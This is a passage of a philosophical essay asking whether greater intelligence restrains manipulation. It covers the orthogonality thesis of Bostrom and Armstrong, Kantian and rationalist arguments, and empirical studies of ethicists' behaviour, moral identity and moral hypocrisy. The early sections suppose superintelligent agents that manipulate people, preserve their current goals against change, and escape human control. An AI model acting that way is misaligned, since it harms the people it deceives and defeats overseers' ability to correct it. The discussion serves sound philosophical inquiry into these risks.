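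The words "almost any" allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals. An intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid, and could change itself, would not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception offers much reassurance about manipulation, because wanting to control other people is not a complicated goal and does not make an agent less intelligent.

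### If Hume was wrong

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), John Danaher sets out what he calls the motivating belief objection. If certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, then a sufficiently intelligent agent would have to have certain goals. These would include moral goals if moral beliefs are among the motivating ones.

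The objection fails if the Humean theory is true. But Bostrom did not want to depend on the Humean theory, so he described three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if that theory is false.

The simplest reason is that the agent has stronger desires. Irving's belief that guilt trips are wrong might make him somewhat reluctant to use one, but he could want Tonya's cooperation more. Danaher expects committed moral realists, who believe there are moral facts we can discover, to reply that knowing these facts would override any other desire. But very few philosophers now go that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers seem to agree that moral motives do not ordinarily override others. A weak moral motive could still matter when little is at stake. For example, Irving might give up a guilt trip that would only have let him choose the restaurant.

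Bostrom's second suggestion is that a highly intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. He defines intelligence as skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and many goals don't require any moral knowledge. Danaher thinks this suggestion is harder to answer, and it seems especially strong for manipulation. To make Tonya feel guilty, Irving has to know what *she* considers wrong, but he can know this as a fact about her without having any moral opinions of his own.

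The remaining possibility is a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires, which Danaher finds hard to imagine. This possibility is also the least relevant to manipulation, because an agent that tracks what people think and plans around it would seem to have something very like beliefs.

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom argues that objective moral facts would not refute this, even if anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them. An agent might be excellent at planning but lack an ability needed to understand those facts fully.

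He illustrates the gap between intelligence and reasonableness with a character from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would, but he goes on planning in the same way.

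Parfit considered this attitude irrational, and most people would probably agree. But the man could still be good at planning. If he had arranged a painful operation for Tuesday, he could predict that he would want to cancel it that morning, and make sure on Monday that he couldn't. He would be using his intelligence effectively to carry out a terrible plan. Similarly, a salesman might care about everyone's ability to decide for themselves except when they were his customers. We could call the exception arbitrary, but his intelligence would not remove it.

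### Armstrong's narrower claim

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, published a longer defence of the orthogonality thesis, *General Purpose Intelligence*, the following year. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complicated for an agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He also doesn't argue that agents can move freely from one goal to another. Since an agent can always be made stupider, he needs to show only that highly intelligent agents with almost any remaining goal could exist.

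Armstrong asks what someone must believe if they think a particular goal can't go with high intelligence. They must think that no training or course of evolution could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal. They must think that a rich society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years to try. They must also think that the society would fail if it pursued the goal itself. Armstrong finds this last claim particularly hard to square with what we know about people. Threatening someone with a gun changes what he is trying to do without changing how intelligent he is, and threats and wages already get intelligent people to work hard at things they would never have chosen, including writing emotional press releases they don't agree with.

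Another of Armstrong's arguments involves an *oracle*, an extremely intelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connected one to an agent of ordinary intelligence with a goal of its own. The agent could ask what would happen if it took each of several actions, then choose the one that best served its goal. The combined system would be extremely intelligent and still have the agent's goal. With an oracle, Irving could find out how Tonya would react to sulking, flattery or an apology without understanding people at all.

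One could object that a sufficiently intelligent oracle might refuse to help Irving. Armstrong replies that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and that it would be strange if only agents with particular goals could have this general skill. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an oracle could have the skill and still refuse to answer. But it would need some motive for refusing, and the dispute is about whether intelligence alone supplies one. Irving could also disguise his purpose by asking something a worried friend might ask, such as "What is Tonya most afraid of?"

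Armstrong describes two ways he could be wrong. There might be some goals that no superintelligence of human design could have, or all such superintelligences might end up with the same few goals. He considers the second much less likely, because every designer with immoral goals would have to fail despite doing everything they could to stop their system from becoming moral. He also quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a computer would have to get at chess before it started feeding the hungry.

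Myers and Everett suggest in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people often assume, without saying so, that a more intelligent machine will be a more moral one. Armstrong admits, though, that some readers will think the claim that intelligence alone gives no restraint is too obvious to need an argument.

### Comforters and swindlers

Manipulation is a good test of the argument because it depends on understanding people, which we tend to think of as a kind of sympathy. Suppose Tonya has just lost her savings. A friend who wants to comfort her has to work out that she is more ashamed than frightened, that she will reject anything that sounds like pity, and that she will feel better if someone asks for her advice. A swindler who wants the rest of her money would benefit from working out the same things, and might ask for her advice about an investment.

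Two agents who predict a person's reactions perfectly will make identical predictions, but they can still want different reactions from her. More accurate predictions do nothing to bring their aims closer together, so we can't rely on cognitive empathy as a restraint.

The swindler wants something that is bad for Tonya, but on Klenk's view an agent can manipulate people without any such aim. Very many goals involve other people, who own things, know things and can get in the way. Even Bostrom's sand-counter might flatter the owner of a beach to get access to the sand. Armstrong observes that agents with almost any final goal would benefit from being able to cooperate with others, which he takes to include skill at negotiating, threatening and cajoling. He adds that such an agent would stop cooperating once it no longer helped.

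Even on Hume's account, intelligence can make an agent less manipulative in some circumstances. He thought that reasoning affects what we do by showing us that a method won't work. If Irving realises that guilt trips only make Tonya avoid him, he will stop using them, although he may replace them with something subtler. Hume also thought that reasoning could arouse a passion by revealing something to feel it about. Suppose Irving loves Tonya and has never noticed how miserable his sulking makes her. If he were intelligent enough to notice, he would be horrified and would stop, but only because he already cared about her.

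The argument is therefore compatible with clever people being kinder on average. If most people care somewhat about others, greater intelligence may often help them act on that concern. It would also make someone who enjoyed making others miserable better at doing so.

### Possible agents and likely ones

The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, and a possible agent may be very unlikely to exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who defend the claim that an intelligent agent *could* have hostile goals and then write as though they had shown that it probably *would*. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence some particular goal. Armstrong expects the builders of the first highly capable systems to aim for a small range of goals, and he treats the thesis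 mainly as a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to give the systems those goals.

There are some reasons to expect intelligence and morality to go together in practice. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) grants that a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at moral reasoning and know more about morality. It cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong gives counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, who did support them, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme. Neither list is a fair sample. Many leading scientists of the time were Jewish or lived in countries at war with Germany, so they had reasons to oppose the Nazis unrelated to their intelligence. The large studies of personality and intelligence are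 better evidence, and they found hardly any relationship in either direction.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the more general objection that intelligence and values do not develop separately. Living things evolved to learn whatever helps them survive and flourish, so their intelligence has values built into it from the start. This may well be true of animals and people, but those values need not include consideration for others. Cats, for example, evolved to pay close attention to mice in order to hunt them.

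A more serious difficulty is that part of the conclusion is built into the definition of intelligence. If intelligence just means skill at finding means to ends, it is unsurprising that it doesn't choose the ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this point against the argument that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. They think the orthogonality thesis is about this narrow, instrumental kind of intelligence, while the prediction that machines will escape human control requires a broader, general kind. If so, the two claims can't together support that conclusion. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the original argument still holds.

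Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence suits his purpose, which is to predict what powerful agents will do, because an agent can be powerful without being reasonable in any richer sense. The definition also fits much ordinary manipulation, which requires little more than skill at using people to reach a goal. But it leaves open whether agents that become very good at planning also tend to acquire other abilities, such as the ability to question their own goals. Many rationalist philosophers, following Kant, think an agent that could question its goals would find reasons to respect other people, whatever it originally wanted.

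## Could good enough reasoning lead an agent to respect others?

Rationalists about ethics think that reasoning can tell us what to aim at, as well as how to get it. On their view, an agent that thought hard enough about its goals would see that it should not manipulate people, and would stop. The oldest version of this view is Socrates' claim that nobody does wrong knowingly. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he argues that everyone wants what is good for himself, so anyone who chooses badly must have misjudged his options. Near pleasures look bigger than distant harms, just as near objects look bigger than distant ones, so Socrates thinks people need skill in measuring pleasures and harms to choose well.

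In the *Gorgias*, Socrates tries a similar argument on Gorgias, who teaches public speaking and boasts that he has talked sick people into treatment when their doctors could not. Gorgias admits that a pupil might misuse the skill, but says he would teach justice to any pupil who did not already know it. Socrates replies that someone who has learned building is a builder, so someone who has learned justice must be just, and a just person would never want to misuse persuasion. But a builder who knows how to put up a sound wall also knows how to put up one that will fall down, and someone who has learned justice might likewise use that knowledge to act unjustly.

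Wang Shouren, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty, held that someone who knows the truth but doesn't practise it does not know it at all (quoted in Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022, *The moral behavior of ethics professors*). His view is very hard to refute, because it implies that anyone who seems to do wrong knowingly didn't really know.

Socrates also has to assume that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. If Irving manipulates Tonya, gets what he wants and never regrets it, Socrates must say that Irving has damaged himself without noticing, which few manipulators would find convincing.

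### A promise Irving does not mean to keep

Kant thought he could show that such behaviour is wrong without claiming that it harms the person who does it. Under his *formula of humanity*, we must treat the humanity in every person never merely as a means, but always also as an end. By "humanity" he meant, roughly, the ability to set one's own goals and act on reasons. Using someone as a means is often harmless. For example, a passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver knows this and has agreed to it.

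Kant's example of treating someone *merely* as a means is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. Many manipulative promises work the same way. Suppose Tonya has a job offer in another city and Irving wants her to stay. He promises her a share of his business if she turns the job down, but he doesn't intend to give it to her.

Irving's plan works only if Tonya makes a decision, so he is relying on her ability to weigh reasons. She agrees to exchange her job for a share of a business, but Irving intends her to give up the job and get nothing. She can't agree to that, because she doesn't know about it, and if she found out, the plan would fail. Kant concluded that the victim of a false promise cannot possibly consent to the way the deceiver is treating him, or share the deceiver's purpose.

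The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in her 1986 essay *The Right to Lie*, points out that this test depends on whether Irving's method gives Tonya a chance to agree, not on whether she would have minded. If she saw through the promise and stayed anyway, she would be doing him a favour rather than accepting his offer.

The test works less well for pressure. Janice could see exactly what her father was doing when he made her feel guilty about New York. A Kantian needs a different objection to his behaviour, perhaps that he didn't care whether her guilt was a good reason to stay at home.

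Kant held that lying is always wrong, and a similar rule against manipulation would stop the interrogator from tricking Tonya in the bomb case. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a less rigid principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under this principle, without special justification, we may not get someone to do something by leading her to expect a return that we don't intend to provide, if we can foresee that she will lose significantly as a result. Scanlon's reason is that everyone wants to direct their efforts towards aims they have chosen, and not have their plans taken over whenever it suits someone else. The principle rules out Irving's promise but could permit the interrogator's trick.

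### What the manipulator is missing

If manipulators are making a mistake, rationalists should be able to say what it is. This is difficult because philosophers disagree about why manipulation is wrong.

Manipulation can be wrong because it harms people, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people think it can also be wrong when it benefits its target. If harm were the only objection, an agent that reliably knew what was good for others would have no reason not to manipulate them into it. Greater intelligence could then make manipulation easier to justify, because the agent would be right more often.

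Another answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy, meaning a person's ability to run her own life. Sarah Buss objects that manipulators usually leave their victims to make their own choices. She also denies that an autonomous person would want to be free of all manipulation, since manipulation is common among people falling in love. Defenders of the autonomy account can reply that false information makes a person less able to achieve the goals she has chosen, even if she still makes her own choices. They also have to explain cases in which manipulation increases a person's autonomy overall, such as when a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more options.

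Claudia Mills gives an answer closer to Kant's. When we reason honestly with someone, we offer her reasons that we think support our proposal. A manipulator cares only whether a reason will move her, so a bad one will do as well as a good one. This account does cover Janice's father, if he would have used her guilt whether or not it was warranted.

Massimo Renzo adds that the manipulator uses his victim's reasoning for his own ends rather than switching it off. He thinks this is also true when someone manipulates a friend for her own good. If Irving tricks Tonya into staying away from an abusive partner, he is still imposing a goal on her, even if the goal is her happiness. Many philosophers would say that his trick is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a reason against it which stronger reasons can outweigh. A sign of this is that it would have been better for him to help her without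 the trick, if he could.

Mills's and Renzo's accounts suit the rationalist best, because they concern something the manipulator already knows. Irving's plan depends on Tonya being someone who acts on reasons, yet he gives this no weight in deciding how to treat her. But Irving, who believes nothing false about Tonya, could admit all of this and still ask why it should matter to him.

An agent reasoning about manipulation may find no single feature that makes it wrong. Patricia Greenspan thinks that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a particular relationship, and that these terms differ between friends, colleagues and strangers. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation, but only when it infringes some other right of the victim's. If she is correct, an agent would need to recognise those rights before it had any reason not to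 manipulate people.

### From one's own agency to other people's

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to show that Irving is already committed to caring about Tonya's agency. She starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons, which they get from what she calls practical identities. These are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a friend, a parent or a doctor. Everyone needs some practical identity, though no particular one, because without any they would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

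Korsgaard argues that our need for such identities comes from being human, in Kant's sense of being able to choose for reasons. Anyone who takes his own reasons seriously therefore treats his humanity as important. If his humanity makes his reasons matter, other people's humanity should make theirs matter too.

A manipulator might accept that everyone values their own humanity but insist that his humanity gives reasons only to him, and Tonya's only to her. Korsgaard replies that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. If someone calls your name as you walk past, you can keep walking, but you will be ignoring her, because you can't hear her call as meaningless noise. In the same way, if Tonya asked Irving how he would like it if someone did this to him, he would have to hear the question as giving him a reason.

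But Irving can understand Tonya's reasons without sharing them. A chess player has to know why her opponent wants to protect his queen, but knowing this doesn't make her want to protect it.

What people value in themselves can also lead them to do terrible things. In a reply printed in the same book, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen describes an idealized member of the Mafia who lives by a code of strength and honour. He can step back from his desires, and when he does, he concludes that his code requires him to go through with something terrible. Korsgaard accepts that he has an obligation of a sort, but thinks that if he kept reflecting, he would find a deeper obligation to give up that way of life. But he could reflect carefully, find his code perfectly coherent and stop there.

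### Singer's escalator

Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that evolution gave us concern for our relatives and for those who return our favours, and that reasoning begins to extend this concern when people have to defend their behaviour to a group. They can't persuade others by saying "It benefits me", so they look for reasons that others could accept from their own points of view. Once someone admits that his interests don't count for more just because they are his, he will find it hard to explain why his family's or his country's should. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who start may end up further along than they meant to go.

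This argument is more plausible as an account of how people came to respect others than as a guarantee that any intelligent agent will. A person who needs his neighbours' approval has to offer them reasons, but he doesn't have to believe those reasons, and a good manipulator will be especially good at finding ones that sound impartial. An agent powerful enough not to need anyone's approval might never start justifying its conduct to others. Singer grants in *Practical Ethics* that behaving unethically is not always irrational.

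Even an agent whose reasoning led it all the way to impartial concern for others might still manipulate people. As a utilitarian, Singer thinks we should give equal weight to everyone's interests and do whatever serves them best overall. An agent that agreed with him might decide to trick Tonya if that would make her and everyone else better off. Kant's objection was that Irving had no right to take the decision away from her, however much he cared.

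### Moral truths and mathematical ones

Another rationalist argument starts from moral realism, the belief that there are moral facts to discover. *Against Coercion* (2026) restates it for artificial intelligence. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, people and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow objective moral values, even if its designers wanted something else.

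The comparison with mathematics has some force. Nobody learned that there are infinitely many prime numbers by seeing them all, and our ancestors did not need to know it in order to survive. People found out by reasoning. If they learned that cruelty is wrong in a similar way, it would be strange for a mind to be brilliant at every kind of reasoning except this one. Applied to manipulation, the argument needs four steps:

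1. A sufficiently good reasoner would discover that it is wrong to manipulate people without a strong justification.
2. It would accept this as a guide to its own behaviour.
3. It would then have some motive not to manipulate people.
4. This motive would be stronger than its motives for doing so.

Discovery is harder in ethics than in mathematics because answers are harder to check. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line and mostly agree about what counts as a mistake. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* says that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, and gives "maybe 60%" odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Careful reasoning can remove contradictions from someone's moral views, but two people who start from different convictions might both end up consistent and still disagree. Kantians,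 for example, find manipulation wrong in itself, while Shlomo Cohen denies that it is even typically bad. But nearly everyone would condemn Irving's false promise, so discovery is probably not the main obstacle in flagrant cases.

An agent could find the arguments against manipulation sound without using their conclusion to choose its goals. Bostrom also argued that agents usually have reason to preserve their present goals, because an agent that comes to want something else is less likely to achieve what it wants now. Irving would therefore have a reason not to read Kant if he suspected that doing so would make him give up tactics that worked.

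The comparison with mathematics also doesn't support the step from moral belief to motivation. Nobody expects a mathematician to treat her friends differently after learning a theorem about prime numbers. Moral beliefs might be different. Philosophers called motivational internalists think that sincerely judging an act wrong always brings some motive not to do it. Dung considers the argument that a superintelligence would be moral if realism and internalism were both true, and replies that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

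The remaining question is how strong the motive is. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler said that if conscience had as much power as it has authority, it would govern the world. Rationalists mostly argue about its authority. Kant knew that people see what they ought to do and then fail to do it, and his claim was about what a *fully* rational agent would do. A brilliant swindler doesn't refute that claim, because Kant could say that the swindler is not fully rational. But then we can't infer full rationality from cleverness, just as we can't infer Aristotle's practical wisdom from it.

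### How ethics professors behave

If thinking carefully about right and wrong makes people better, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about voting, giving to charity, eating meat and replying to students' emails, among other things, and checked some of the answers against records of actual behavior. Ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, but they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue.

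The gap between moral belief and behavior is clearest in the results for meat. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) report in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* that 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. When asked about their last evening meal, 37% of ethicists said they had eaten such meat, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of other professors. Ethicists reported eating fewer meat meals per week, but the professors' weekly figures didn't fit with their answers about the previous evening, so some of them were probably making themselves look better.

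In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 measures from their studies and counted bad behaviour in 20.8% of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1% of 9,568 observations of other philosophers. Some of the norms they used are debatable, such as belonging to a professional society, but most ethicists surveyed endorsed that one.

None of the 17 measured manipulation. The closest were probably those involving honesty or taking advantage of others. In the survey, 56% of each group of philosophers gave at least one answer that looked dishonest. At a conference that couldn't make speakers pay the registration fee, 74% of those in ethics sessions paid, compared with 76% of the others. The researchers also asked philosophers to rate particular colleagues' moral behaviour, and these ratings might reflect manipulation if the raters had noticed it. Forty-four per cent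 rated an ethicist above a specialist in another area of philosophy, while 30% did the reverse. The difference fell just short of statistical significance and came mainly from respondents who worked on ethics.

Studies outside the United States have found a similar pattern. According to Hou and colleagues, Schönegger and Wagner's replication in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists behaved no better on average, although they disapproved more of eating meat and reported eating less of it. Hou and colleagues' own survey, in mainland China, found no significant differences between ethicists and other professors on most issues. They added a question about lying, and the two groups did not differ significantly even in how wrong they thought it was. Only about 8% of the professors they contacted replied, though, so the respondents may not be typical.

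These studies count against the idea that a career of moral reasoning greatly improves people's general behaviour. They don't rule out an effect, because the professors chose their own subjects. Perhaps some people take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and would have behaved worse without it.

Rust and Schwitzgebel also suggest that reflection might improve only the particular behaviour someone reflects on. An ethicist who spends years on trolley problems may never think about how she gets her way in department meetings. Consistent with this, 3% of people at conference sessions on environmental ethics left rubbish behind, compared with 12% of others, but the 3% was only two people out of 67.

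But reasoning may mostly defend conclusions people have already reached. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares it to a lawyer working for a client. Rust and Schwitzgebel don't accept an extreme version of this view, but they cite evidence that philosophers, perhaps especially those with doctorates in ethics, may be particularly prone to adopt moral principles that justify judgements they have already made. If so, a clever person who wanted to manipulate someone might just come up with a better excuse for doing it.

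### What a class on eating meat changed

Researchers can test cause and effect better with students, because they can compare those who have studied a moral question with similar students who have studied another. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes in California. About half read a short article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video that included footage of factory farms. The others did the same kind of work on charitable giving. Singer, whose writing has persuaded many people to become vegetarians, expected the first group to buy less meat, and so did Cokelet. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because of his results with professors.

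Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases large enough to be a full meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

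This doesn't prove that the students were responding to the argument. The video may have upset them, and all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a follow-up with 730 students, in which most of the assistants were not vegetarians and only half the students were shown the video. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers could match, but did not change in a comparison group that had not taken the classes. Students with vegetarian and non-vegetarian assistants changed by similar amounts.

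The film made no detectable difference to what students said about meat, but it may have affected what they bought. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw it and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't. The smaller fall was barely statistically significant, and was undetectable when the researchers looked only at larger purchases. So reading and discussion probably changed behaviour by themselves, but the evidence is much firmer when they were combined with the film's pictures of suffering animals.

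Other attempts to change what people eat have had mixed results. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), 102 British students chose a meal for a formal dinner. About 20% of those who had watched a video on the environmental or ethical case against meat chose the plant-based meal, and none of the others did, but there were too few students to show an effect for either video separately. In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) found that people did not change what they ate even when their intentions changed greatly.

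Together, the studies of students make it hard to claim that moral argument never affects behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop manipulation. Many of the students had probably never heard a careful case against eating meat, whereas most people already disapprove of manipulation and would learn less from a class on it. Some might even become more accepting of manipulation if they read Buss or Cohen. The closest evidence comes from two laboratory studies of honesty discussed in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, a review of earlier research. Together with two studies of charitable giving, they suggested no overall effect of ethics teaching, but the review describes this evidence as too limited for a firm conclusion.

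Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because people can easily tell when they are buying it. They point out that someone who resolves to avoid dishonesty can often find an excuse, and may not notice when the resolution applies. Both problems are probably worse with manipulation. Janice's father could take a class on guilt trips, agree with all of it, and still tell Janice how worried he was about New York without seeing that as a guilt trip.

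## How far do people's moral beliefs govern what they do?

Most people disapprove of lying, cheating and taking advantage of their friends, and few had to study ethics to reach these views. Psychologists who have tried to measure how much such views influence behaviour usually find a small effect.

Much of this research concerns moral identity. In one common questionnaire, people read nine words such as "caring", "fair" and "honest", picture someone with these qualities, and say how far they agree with statements such as "It would make me feel good to have these characteristics." *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. The correlation was about as strong for avoiding antisocial behaviour as for helping people.

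A correlation of 0.22 means that moral identity and moral behavior share about 5% of their variation. If we split a large group of people into two halves by moral identity, about 57% of the top half would behave better than the typical person, compared with about 43% of the bottom half. So if Tonya learns that Irving cares a lot about being a good person, she should be only slightly less worried about him.

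The real link could be weaker than this. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, and someone who likes to think of herself as kind may remember her kindnesses better than her lapses. The correlation was lowest in studies that measured moral identity indirectly or tried to bring it to mind in the laboratory. But a short questionnaire measures character crudely, which makes correlations look smaller than they are.

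Moral identity did not predict behaviour much better than moral judgement or moral emotions did. The research on emotions, mostly on children, shows how someone can know a rule without feeling bound by it. Four- and five-year-olds understand that it is wrong to push another child off a swing. But when asked how the child who did the pushing feels, they often say he feels happy because he got the swing. Most children don't expect him to feel bad until they are seven or eight.

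*The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior* (Malti and Krettenauer, 2013) combined 42 studies of 8,009 children and adolescents. Those who expected wrongdoers to feel guilty behaved less antisocially, a link equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2, and were somewhat more helpful. The link with antisocial behaviour was stronger when researchers asked children how they themselves would feel than when they asked how a character in a story would. Expecting to feel guilty may stop children from hurting others, or children who have hurt others and enjoyed it may just be reporting how they felt.

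### Reminding people of what they believe

Beliefs might have little effect because people aren't thinking about them at the time. If so, a reminder should help. *Forced to Face the Truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 400 studies of moral reminders, which governments, companies and charities use to encourage people to behave better. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, enough for a typical person who received a reminder to behave better than about 59% of those who did not.

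Reminders backfired in 12% of the studies. Telling people about the consequences of their behaviour worked particularly well, while telling them what others approve of was more likely to backfire. So Irving might respond better to hearing how miserable Tonya was the last time he sulked than to hearing that people disapprove of sulking.

Another meta-analysis, *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), also found a small average effect. According to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact*, the researchers found no condition in which the effect was negative, though bossy language made appeals less effective. The two analyses are compatible, since appeals can backfire in particular studies even if no type of appeal backfires on average.

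One of the most famous experiments on moral reminders failed to replicate. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people cheated less on number puzzles after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. When they had a chance to cheat, they claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled ten books from school. Collins recounts in *Does a moral reminder decrease cheating?* that 25 research teams later repeated the experiment with 5,786 people in total. In the main analysis, people who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles than those who had recalled books.

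Some studies of dishonesty have failed to replicate and, more seriously, journals have retracted several papers on the subject after allegations of data fraud. If journals have also been more likely to publish studies in which the reminders worked, their true average effect is probably smaller than 0.24.

### Convictions about means and about ends

General measures of moral identity may miss what matters most, which is how strongly someone feels about the particular thing he is tempted to do. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies this by asking people how closely their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews about two decades of this work. If two people are both certain about an issue and think it important, but only one regards it as a moral matter, they will behave differently.

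People tend to experience their moral convictions as facts that hold for everyone, and they feel obliged to act on them. In three studies of campus disputes, including a strike by graduate assistants, this sense of obligation helped explain why people with stronger convictions were more willing to take part. Their expectations of making a difference did not help explain it.

Moral convictions also hold up unusually well under social pressure. People often go along with a majority because they want to be liked or assume the others know better, but those with strong moral convictions tend to stick to their position, even in public. Suppose Irving takes a job selling holiday flats and finds that his manager and all his colleagues frighten elderly customers into signing. He will probably soon do the same if he merely thinks it is bad manners, but he is more likely to refuse if he has a moral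 conviction against it.

However, the same research shows that moral convictions can make people less scrupulous. In one study, people read about a criminal defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by vigilantes before his trial. Those convinced he was guilty thought his death was equally fair either way. When his guilt was unclear, whether he had received a fair trial did affect people's view of the outcome.

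UIC Today's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views* describes a similar pattern in how people respond to lies. In the experiment, people judged a speaker's monologue on federal funding for women's reproductive services. All groups valued honesty, but they were more accepting of a lie that served a moral goal they shared, and they condemned speakers on the other side whether or not the speakers' statements were true.

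People can even become less honest about unrelated things after an outcome offends their moral convictions. In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler predicted that seeing such an outcome would make people more willing to break rules. They showed people legal decisions, then handed out a questionnaire with a pen and asked for both back at the end. People were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions.

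Whether a moral conviction restrains a manipulator therefore depends on what it is about. Believing that it is wrong to play on people's fears gives him a reason to stop, but believing that his goal is morally required may make him feel that he has a reason to continue. Janice's father is sure that New York is dangerous and that a good parent would keep his daughter away from it. The more strongly he believes this, the less likely he is to ask whether it was fair to make her feel guilty.

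Nearly all of these studies concern convictions about political causes, so they are much better evidence about the second kind of person than about the first. The studies of vigilantes and lying also measured what people would excuse in others, and people may well be stricter or more lenient about their own actions.

### Wanting to look fair

Some people who seem to have moral principles may mainly want to appear to have them. The psychologist Daniel Batson tested this in a series of experiments, which Sie (2015) describes in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*. Each participant had to assign one task to himself and another to a stranger. One task was easy and earned a raffle ticket that might win 30 dollars, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The participant chose alone, and the stranger would never know that anyone had chosen.

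In a simple version of the experiment, 16 out of 20 people gave themselves the better task. On a scale from 1 to 9, those 16 rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average, while the people who gave the better task away rated theirs at 8.4.

Batson then told participants that most people thought it fairest to give both sides an equal chance, and supplied a coin that they could flip if they wanted to. Half of them flipped it. Fair flips would have given about half of these people the dull task. Instead, nine out of ten got the better one, which would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. Those who did not use the coin also took the better task 90% of the time. Flipping the coin didn't help the strangers, but it made participants feel better about themselves. Those who flipped rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who didn't.

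Batson labelled the sides of the coin in case some people had honestly lost track of which side meant what, and the results stayed the same. He also had observers secretly watch who ignored the coin. The cheats rated their choice at 5.56, lower than honest flippers might have rated theirs but higher than the 3.89 given by people who had openly taken the better task without flipping.

Hanging a mirror in the room, which makes people more self-aware, stopped the cheating with the coin. But it worked this well only when the researchers had also stressed that a fair method was best. When they had not, some participants changed their standards instead of their behaviour. Four out of 14 said that the most moral choice was to give oneself the better task, an answer nobody had given in earlier versions.

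These groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran a larger version online with 1,151 people, who had to choose between five and twenty minutes of arithmetic. In the two studies that used a real coin, 343 people said they would flip one, and 69% of them reported winning the shorter task. If the coins were fair, about half of them lost, so roughly two in five of the losers lied about the result. The rest told the truth, even though it meant fifteen more minutes of arithmetic and nobody could have caught them lying.

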